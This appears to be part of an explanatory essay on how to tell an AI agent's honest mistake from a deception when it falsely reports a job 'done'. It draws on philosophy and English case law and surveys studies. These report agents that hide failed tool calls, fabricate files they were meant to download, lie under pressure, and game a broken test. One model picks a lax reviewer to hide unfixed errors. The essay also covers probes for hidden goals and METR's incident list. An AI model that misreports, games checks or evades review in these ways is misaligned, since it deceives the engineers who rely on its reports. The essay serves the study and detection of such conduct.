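Clifford thinks the owner should have had the ship examined before letting her sail, however sure he felt. But he doubts that a rule about actions alone is enough, because people who are already convinced don't investigate as fairly as people who are in doubt. The agent that kept checking a frozen log file for eight hours, and kept explaining it away, is a good example.

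Clifford concludes that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The shipowner is too special a case to prove that, because he had doubts and suppressed them, much like the model that argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation. The agent in the invented cloud deletion example had no doubts, because it never considered that a backup might be on the same volume.

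Clifford's rule also allows more action than it seems to, because he accepts that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. An agent could therefore try a likely fix, if it has permission, as long as it doesn't report its guess as a fact.

### What James's reply covers

The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), objects that Clifford cares too much about avoiding error and too little about finding the truth. A person who believes nothing avoids every false belief but also misses the true ones.

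James lets people believe beyond the evidence only when the evidence can't settle the question, both options seem possible to them, and the choice is important and unavoidable. He mainly has religion in mind, but he also defends beliefs that help make themselves true. For example, a man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will probably be friendlier, and so more likable.

The shipowner's choice was important and, in one sense, unavoidable. According to Princeton University's notes on James's essay *The Will to Believe*, a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, since declining to choose amounts to not doing it. But a shipwright could have inspected the ship and settled whether she was sound, and the owner's confidence did not make the hull any stronger. James advises waiting for evidence on questions of physical fact, which rarely need an immediate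 answer. He also defends a right to believe "at our own risk", whereas the shipowner was risking other people's lives.

James's argument works better for a promise such as "we will finish by Friday", because making the promise may encourage the team to finish. It also applies to emergencies. Suppose a disk will fill up in two minutes and stop a company's order system, and an agent can prevent this only by deleting a folder it has not examined. The agent has no time to examine it, and waiting is as much a choice as deleting. But the agent doesn't have to *say* that the folder is unneeded. It can tell the engineer that it doesn't know and let her decide which risk to take.

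### Careless statements in court

In 1883, the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth, England, announced in a prospectus that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

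The Court of Appeal found the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as a form of disbelief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. A speaker does not commit fraud by making a false statement they honestly believe, even on poor grounds.

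The directors made the same mistake for different reasons. One, a barrister named Wilde, knew the company needed the Board's consent but thought the Board had practically given it by raising no objection to the company's plans. Another had understood from the company's solicitors that everything was in order. Derry also knew consent was needed but did not think of it when the company issued the prospectus.

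Every director except Wilde had improperly accepted money from the company's promoters, so Herschell examined their evidence with suspicion. But Wilde, who was not paid, had made the same mistake, and so had a general who reported to the Board of Trade. Herschell concluded that a reasonable person in the directors' position might well have believed what they said they believed.

The House of Lords thus made the quality of the evidence a test of sincerity. If a belief has no reasonable basis at all, a court may decide that the speaker never really held it. Herschell added that someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or deliberately avoids asking about them, has no honest belief. Clifford calls his shipowner sincere but blames him anyway. If the shipowner had told the passengers that the ship was sound, Herschell might have denied that he was sincere.

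Forming a belief carelessly is different from having no belief. Alexi, a legal research site, quotes Lord Diplock as saying in a later defamation case, *Horrocks v Lowe*, that indifference to the truth should not be confused with "carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality" in coming to believe something.

Herschell reached his decision reluctantly. He thought the law should require people who ask the public for money to take care that what they say is true, but he believed Parliament would have to make that change. According to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, Parliament did so for company directors the next year, in the Directors Liability Act 1890, and the court's definition of fraud still stands.

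English judges later extended liability for careless statements well beyond company directors. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, reported in 1964, an advertising agency placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* describes how the agency, through its own bank, asked the client's bank about the client's finances. The reply was favorable but given "without responsibility", and the agency lost a substantial sum by relying on it.

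The House of Lords decided that an honest but careless speaker can sometimes be liable. According to Skrine's *Mind Your Words*, Lord Reid required that the listener was relying on the speaker to take reasonable care, and that the speaker knew this or ought to have known it. Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* notes that the client's bank was not liable because of its disclaimer. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* reproduces a passage in which one judge described the speaker's responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken".

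Lord Reid thought that a person who knows others are relying on him can refuse to answer, answer with a warning, or answer plainly and accept a duty of care. The warning may be that he takes no responsibility, or that he hasn't made the inquiries a careful answer would need. Both may protect the speaker, but only the second tells the listener what is missing. An engineer learns more from "I have not run the tests" than from a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. (These cases concern people and companies. They don't settle who is liable for what an agent writes.)

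### Speech without concern for the truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) describes speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. One of his examples comes from Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad. As Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein objected that she wasn't trying to describe her feelings accurately, not that she had made a careless mistake.

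Frankfurt argues that a liar has to think he knows the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter needs no opinion about the truth and may turn out to be right. He compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a counterfeit because of how someone made it. Clifford likewise judged the shipowner's belief by how he came to hold it, not by whether it was true.

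Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't understand. An agent may be in this position if it is told to report whether its work succeeded but has no way to find out. It could admit it doesn't know, but Damani and colleagues showed that a common training reward gives no credit for doing so.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to language models in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that such models produce plausible text and are indifferent to whether it is true. They call "hallucination" a misleading name for the resulting errors because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive the world and failing. They separate "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They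 think ChatGPT clearly produces the soft kind.

Frankfurt's own definition makes the charge of bullshitting harder to prove. His bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to, by hiding that he doesn't care about the truth. The interpretation in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) also makes deception central, as the title indicates. If a model has no intentions, it can't deceive anyone in this sense.

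There is also evidence that agents respond to the facts. In Li and colleagues' study, they usually acted on the errors their tools reported, which a system indifferent to the truth in everything it wrote would not do. But agents in the study also claimed to have verified work that had failed. Frankfurt's term therefore seems to fit particular statements better than a whole model.

### "All tests pass"

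Suppose an agent changes some code and reports that the code passes all 212 of the automated tests that check its behavior, when in fact it fails one. The report could be anything from an honest error to a deception, depending on what happened before the agent wrote it.

| Step | What happened | Would Clifford allow the belief? | Would it be fraud under *Derry v Peek*, if a person did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
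| Honest error on good evidence | The agent ran all the tests on the final code, and the test program reported 212 passes. An unknown fault in that program hid one failure. | Yes | No |
| Unwarranted but sincere assurance | All the tests passed, then the agent made one more edit. It believed the edit was harmless and didn't run them again. | No | No |
| Indifference to truth | The agent never ran the tests and had no belief about them. It wrote the sentence because reports of finished work usually include one like it. | There is no belief to allow | Yes |
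| Deception | The agent saw the failure and wrote the sentence so that the engineer would accept the code. | The agent believes the opposite | Yes |

An engineer reads the same assurance whether or not the agent checked its work. *Hedley Byrne*, the English case on liability for negligent statements, is most relevant to an agent that makes one more edit after its last check and then reports success without checking again. A person who did the same in good faith would not be committing fraud, but might be liable for negligence if someone was relying on the report.

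How much an agent must check before its belief is warranted depends on the time and money the check takes and on what could go wrong. If the last edit has a 1% chance of breaking something that would cost $2,000 to repair, the expected loss is $20. If rerunning the tests takes two minutes, it is clearly worthwhile. If it takes ten hours and costs $300, the agent could reasonably skip it, but should then report that the tests passed before the last edit.

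Suppose the agent avoids running a test because it suspects the test will fail. It doesn't know that its report is false, but it is avoiding the truth rather than being indifferent to it. Herschell would treat it like the agent that saw the failure.

The steps describe how the speaker relates to the truth, not how much damage the assurance does. A sincere mistake about a bank's payment system can do far more damage than a deliberate lie about a color on a web page.

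### Does "done" mean "checked"?

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. In *Knowing and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues for a stricter rule, that one should assert only what one knows. One reason he gives is that a listener can nearly always ask, "How do you know?"

Another reason comes from lotteries. If someone holds one of a million tickets, the ticket has almost certainly lost, but a person who hasn't seen the result would be wrong to tell the holder flatly that it lost. Similarly, an agent whose code passes its tests 99.9% of the time should not write "all tests pass" based on that record alone, because an engineer would take the sentence to mean that the agent had seen a result.

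Jennifer Lackey has proposed a weaker rule than Williamson's, requiring only that the statement would be reasonable to believe. The agent misled by a faulty test program met Lackey's rule but broke Williamson's, because nobody can know something false, although it had a good excuse. The agent that skipped a quick rerun after its last edit broke both. Only a rule that requires nothing beyond sincere belief would clear it, and some philosophers defend such a rule.

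"Done" is less specific than "all tests pass". A programmer can naturally say, "I've fixed the bug, but I haven't tested it." Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel what their words would otherwise suggest, and here the second clause cancels the suggestion that the fix was tested. "All tests pass, but I haven't run them" sounds much stranger, because running the tests is the normal way to find out whether they pass.

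Without such a warning, what "done" implies depends on the job. An agent asked to send a transfer request can say "done" once it has sent the request. An agent asked to get a file to another site can say "done" only if it has good reason to think the file is there, and an accepted request is not reason enough. The engineer can reduce the ambiguity by stating in her instructions what the agent must have seen before it reports a job done.

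## How can an honest mistake be told from a deception?

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to copy 50,000 customer records into a new database and report when they have all arrived. The agent replies, "Done. All 50,000 records copied." A week later she finds that 1,200 are missing. The copying tool had given the agent a 900-line log, and line 412 recorded that the new database had rejected 1,200 records.

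The agent may have overlooked that line, written "done" out of habit, or noticed the rejections and kept quiet about them.

### What the agent had seen

The transcript is the easiest evidence to get. If the rejected records had not appeared in the log, the agent would have had no sign of them, and an honest mistake would be the obvious explanation. Line 412 did record them, so the agent could have known, but the transcript doesn't show whether it noticed the line. The same uncertainty applies to the agent that declared a fix live after a health check showed the old version. The agent's next steps are more revealing. If it tried again to copy exactly those 1,200 records, it had noticed that they were rejected.

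*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the contrary evidence was much harder to miss. The researchers gave agents running on 11 models 200 simple tasks, each with a built-in problem, such as a broken file-opening tool. Another AI model then judged whether the agent's final answer admitted the problem.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average across 11 models |
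|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Answered without admitting it | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without admitting it | 76.4% |
| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent had no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

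Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition doesn't mention belief. A report counts as deceptive if it indicates success when the transcript shows failure, so an honest mistake would count too. An honest mistake is less plausible here than with a 900-line log, because the tools' messages were short and clear. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, got the result "Dose found: None", and answered with a specific dose.

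The strongest cases for deception are those where an agent wrote a document itself, such as a medical record, and saved it under the name of the file it was supposed to download. This happened in 22% of the tasks where the agent had no download tool and 45% of those where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues excluded documents that contained any hint that they were made up. It is hard to see how an agent could believe it had downloaded a file when its own transcript shows it writing that file.

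Even so, an agent may fail to report a problem because the task doesn't allow for it. Many of the questions required a fixed format, such as one letter from a list of options. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement in further tests of three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rate, from 64% to 25% for one model. The agents could therefore often recognize and report the problem, but did not do so by default. Guo and colleagues think this could happen without any aim to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

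*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated house, where they saw only what a robot's camera would show. They got no feedback on whether an action had worked, and they had to end each task with a report. For each of ten models, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, not even by moving closer to the object it was looking for.

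An agent could falsely report success because it misread its camera images or because it usually ends tasks with "success". Chen and colleagues say their test can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only what the agent did.

The researchers also told the agents when an object was out of reach and when something blocked their path. If false reports come from ignorance, better information should reduce them. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's fell by less than four, and it still made them in about half of its tasks. The extra signals did not indicate whether the task was done, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was indifferent or dishonest.

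### Asking again without pressure

The engineer can also repeatedly ask the agent how many records are in the new database, in a setting where it has nothing to gain from a false answer. If it answers 50,000 every time, it probably believed its report.

Ren and colleagues used this method in MASK, a collection of 1,500 test cases. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as whether more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020. The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. It then answers three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the fact is yes-or-no. Another model converts each answer into a value, such as "yes" or "11.4%", and a program compares the values. The case counts as a lie only if the neutral answers agree with one another but contradict the answer given under pressure.

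Lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. People who labeled 150 cases by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven is tolerable when comparing models, but worrying when an engineer has to judge a single claim that a task is done.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the closest newer figures use a different method. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 334 of the MASK items and used another model to look for deception in their reasoning and answers. Without any instruction to answer falsely, GLM-4.7-Flash was deceptive in 22% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 27% and GPT-OSS-20B in 8%. Because the methods differ, these lower rates don't show that newer models lie less.

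Smith and colleagues doubt that all the lies in MASK are real lies. In one case the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and has to answer the president's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze, so it seems to have been writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that thinks it is writing fiction may not be lying, just as an actor isn't lying when he says false lines on stage.

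This objection is weaker in the case of the 1,200 missing records, because the engineer gave the agent a real job. Her question, though, may change what the agent believes. If it answers 48,800, it may have known all along, or it may have read line 412 for the first time when she asked. She can reduce this problem by starting several copies of the agent from just before it wrote its report and asking each one. But the log is already in their transcripts, and any question about the count may prompt them to check it.

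Asking a model for a probability can reveal doubts that its answer doesn't show. Asad and colleagues asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When models gave deceptive answers, they often rated their ability to defend the answer well above its chance of being correct. A low estimate that the answer was correct was a good warning sign of deception. On the scale used earlier for AI judges, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, this sign scored up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a false answer and up to 0.89 when it had not.

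The method failed with some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting. Those models rated their false answers as probably correct. The training may have changed what they believed, or only what they reported believing, and the engineer can't find out which by asking the same model another question. OpenAI has trained a model to confess, which is meant to make such self-reports more honest, but the engineer would still need a way to check them.

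### Telling the agent that someone will look

Learning that a colleague will count the records gives an agent a reason to change its report if it is hiding that some are missing, but not if it believes they all arrived. In 2026, researchers used this idea to investigate task gaming, in which an agent does something that looks like completing a task but isn't.

In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic test for both requirements was out of service. In one run, the model met the time limit by letting the charts look different, noted that the automatic checks would not catch this, and submitted the work as a success. The researchers then re-ran the model from just before that decision. When they told it that the test was working again, it stopped submitting the altered charts. Telling it that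 the test was still out of service made little difference, so it was probably responding to the chance of being caught and not just to a reminder about the test. The model cheated in this way in two of 77 ordinary runs.

The same model made another false report that did not depend on avoiding a check. Other work was slowing the computer down, and the measured times jumped between about 160 and 810 milliseconds, never falling below 150. The model measured one part of the program at 129 milliseconds, guessed that the rest took 20, concluded that the total was 149, and submitted the work. When the researchers told it that the automatic test was working again, it still submitted in 55 of 57 re-runs, compared with 73 of 96 without the notice. It often reasoned that it could try again if the test failed.

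That looks more like wishful thinking than deception. It may also have been a kind of indifference, since a model that relies on the test to check its claim doesn't seem to have a firm belief about whether the claim is true.

But the model was not always honest about its evidence. When an automated reviewer asked whether the model had verified the time limit, it replied with invented measurements in 109 of 691 re-runs (16%). It may have sincerely thought the program was fast enough and still misrepresented why it thought so. The engineer should therefore examine "all 50,000 records copied" separately from "I counted them", because the agent could have believed the first and made up the second.

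The researchers found clearer deception in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its job was to add an automatic check for a certain kind of programming error and fix any errors the check found. The researchers took runs in which it had left the errors in place and let it choose how a reviewer would examine its work. It almost always chose the review that would miss the problem, whereas it always chose the thorough review when it had fixed the errors. When asked whether the work was complete and correct, the model acknowledged in its reasoning 92% of the time that it was not, but told the researchers so only 33% of the time.

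Letting an agent choose who reviews its work is a better way to tell a mistake from a deception than warning it that someone will check. If the engineer tells her agent, before it reports, that a colleague will count the records, an honest but careless agent may recheck the log and correct its report. The warning would then change the report even though the agent had nothing to hide. Offering a choice of reviewers after the report avoids much of this problem. Carelessness doesn't explain why an agent would prefer a colleague who reads its summary to one who counts the records. However, the agent may guess that the offer is a test.

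Many false reports show no sign of a plan to deceive. Researchers tried 20 models on tasks such as fixing a bug when the project's tests could not run, and looked for reports that concealed the problem. In another task, DeepSeek v4 Pro could not take a screenshot the user had asked for, so it made a placeholder image instead, and in 22 of 175 runs it did not tell the user. The reasoning before misleading reports was typically something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers suspect that training rewarded good-sounding reports until the models wrote them out of habit, but they can't rule out an intention to deceive that the models did not write down. So the absence of a plan in an agent's reasoning doesn't prove that its report was sincere.

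Smith and colleagues compare this kind of habit to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have no idea what its owner believes and may only have learned that whining opens the door. An agent may have learned to write "done" in much the same way. One test is whether the dog behaves differently when its owner is obviously skeptical.

### Reading what happens inside the model

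If the agent's words and actions are ambiguous, someone with access to the model itself can examine its internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers of calculation before it produces each piece of text. A probe is a small program trained to recognize a pattern in those numbers. The simplest kind calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

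Here h is a list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Researchers use many labeled examples to adjust w and b until the score is close to 1 for falsehoods and close to 0 for honest statements.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labeled transcripts to detect statements that the model believes to be false. Some of their probes are larger than the simple one above and combine activations from six layers and many words. To test a transcript, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the model replies "Yes" and "No".

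In one test, two models denied in the same words that they had a certain hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal and the other had not, so nobody could tell from the words alone which one was lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The results were less consistent across all eight models trained to have and deny a hidden goal. On the scale where guessing scores 0.5, the probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. A much simpler method did about as well overall, with a median score of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes. It asked the model whether it had been truthful and used the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. In this test, reading the model's internal activity therefore added little to what those probabilities already showed.

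When lies are rare, even a 3% error rate causes many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 reports were lies, a probe with the error rates from the test of the two models would catch 94 of them and flag 297 honest reports, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. The probe would be more useful to the engineer after she found a false report, when the chance of deception is already higher.

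A probe also can't find errors that the agent hasn't detected. If 1,200 of 50,000 records are missing but the agent believes that all of them arrived, a perfect probe will correctly classify its report as honest.

### How can anyone know that a detector works?

To measure a probe's error rate, researchers need examples they already know to be honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has good enough examples of strategic deception, by which they mean a system methodically causing a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do. If researchers could reliably tell that, they could already do much of what the probe is meant to do.

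Unstable beliefs make it harder to label a false statement as a mistake or a deception. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and assume that the model still holds it in another. But instructions can change what a model believes, as seemed to happen when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. An apparent lie may then be an honest statement of a new belief. Training a model to hold a particular belief doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to check that the training worked.

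One response, which Hollinsworth and colleagues adopt, is to look for knowing falsehoods. Researchers then need to establish what the model believed, but not whether it intended to deceive. Smith and colleagues find the idea promising because a model that deceives strategically needs to be able to say things it believes to be false. They argue that if a model misleads people using only true statements, an investigator can ask it follow-up questions until it has to either admit the truth or lie. But the difficulties with role-play and unstable beliefs remain, since both concern what the model believes.

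Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to those customers, but only 2% of those made to users identified as being on a free plan. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the denials were sincere and the probe was correct not to flag them; if not, it missed almost every lie. Telling which is true would require a separate measure of what the model believed.

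Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of belief also causes a problem in the example of the missing records. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence of it, if the model states it under neutral conditions but contradicts it under pressure, or if the model must have absorbed it to do well in training. Most of their training data relies on the first criterion. By that criterion, line 412 could make the agent's "done" a knowing falsehood, even if the agent never took the line in.

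The rule is reasonable for a short conversation in which the contrary fact is obvious. It is much less reliable when that fact is one line among 900 and the engineer needs to distinguish an agent that overlooked it from one that concealed it. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong, but they checked the labels against a similar definition, so their estimate would not reveal this kind of error.

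### Grading deception by how well it was hidden

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids some of these questions by grading what agents did to conceal their actions. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intentions, and grades each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

The deception grade has four levels, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch the agent. The top level is for agents that would resist an active investigation. Within each level, an AI grader scores how hard the deception would have been to discover. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

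These grades help a company decide how closely to watch its agents, but they wouldn't help the engineer decide whether her agent was deceptive. She could find out that "done" was false by counting the records, so even a deliberate lie would probably get a low grade. An honest mistake about where backups are stored could be much harder to discover.

The list also can't show how common deception is. METR chose the 18 cases it found most interesting from its own tests and took 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so companies that publish more will have more incidents on the list. METR warns that many of the public descriptions contain very little information, which makes the cases harder to grade.

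### Putting the evidence together

The engineer can combine her evidence using Bayes' theorem. Suppose that before investigating, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent made an honest mistake (careful or careless), a 30% chance that it wrote "done" without regard to the facts, and a 10% chance that it was deceiving her. The other figures in the table are her estimates of how likely each finding would be under each explanation. All the figures are invented.

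| | Honest mistake | Indifference | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before investigating | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The log contains the rejected records | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| The agent answers 48,800 to a neutral question | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| The false "done" disappears when the agent expects a count | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The log alone changes the three chances to 33%, 42% and 25%. An honest mistake becomes less likely, but deception is still the least likely.

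If she also observes the other two findings, she multiplies each column:

- honest mistake: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024
- indifference: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0300
- deception: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0576

Dividing each result by their total gives a 3% chance of an honest mistake, 33% of indifference and 64% of deception. If the log is the same, but the agent answers 50,000 to the neutral question and repeats its false report when it expects a count, the chances become 64% for an honest mistake, still 33% for indifference and 3% for deception. The two tests are poor at identifying indifference because an agent that writes "done" out of habit gives mixed results.

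Multiplying the figures assumes that, under each explanation, one finding doesn't make another more likely, and that assumption may be wrong. An honest agent that overlooked line 412 might find it when she asks the neutral question and again when she warns it about a count, because both make it reread the log. If an honest agent that answers 48,800 also drops its false report 60% of the time, instead of 10%, the chance of an honest mistake rises from 3% to 14%.

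A warning from a probe could outweigh all of this. If the probe flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest statements, a warning multiplies the odds of deception against an honest mistake by about 31. But in the free-plan case, the probe flagged the supposed lies no more often than honest statements, so a warning there would not have changed the odds. The engineer would need to know which case was closer to hers, and nobody has tested these probes on long logs with one overlooked line.

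### Why the cause matters

Whether the agent lied or made a mistake, the engineer has to restore the 1,200 records. She should also have a program compare the two databases before she accepts another "done", since that would catch a lie as easily as a mistake. If every job had such a quick and complete check, she could often leave the question of the agent's sincerity to its developer. But many jobs have no such check, so she needs to know whether the agent was lying or mistaken.

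If the agent made an honest mistake, she can change the copying tool to show the number of rejected records in the last line of the log. If it writes "done" out of habit, a clearer log may not help, and she should require each report to include a count taken directly from the database. If it hid the rejections, she should stop relying on its reports, limit what it can change, and tell its developer.

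A wrong diagnosis can leave the cause of the failure in place. If the operator decides that an honest agent lied and replaces it, the new agent will get the same 900-line log and may overlook the same line. If she treats a lie as an oversight and makes the log clearer, that will fix this job, but the agent may hide the next failure somewhere she hasn't thought to look.

The cause also affects which of the agent's earlier jobs she should recheck first. Suppose it has finished 300 jobs, 20 of which produced long logs like this one. She can begin with those 20 if the agent made an honest mistake, but if it deceived her, any of the 300 reports may be false, and she should begin with the jobs whose results nobody was likely to check.
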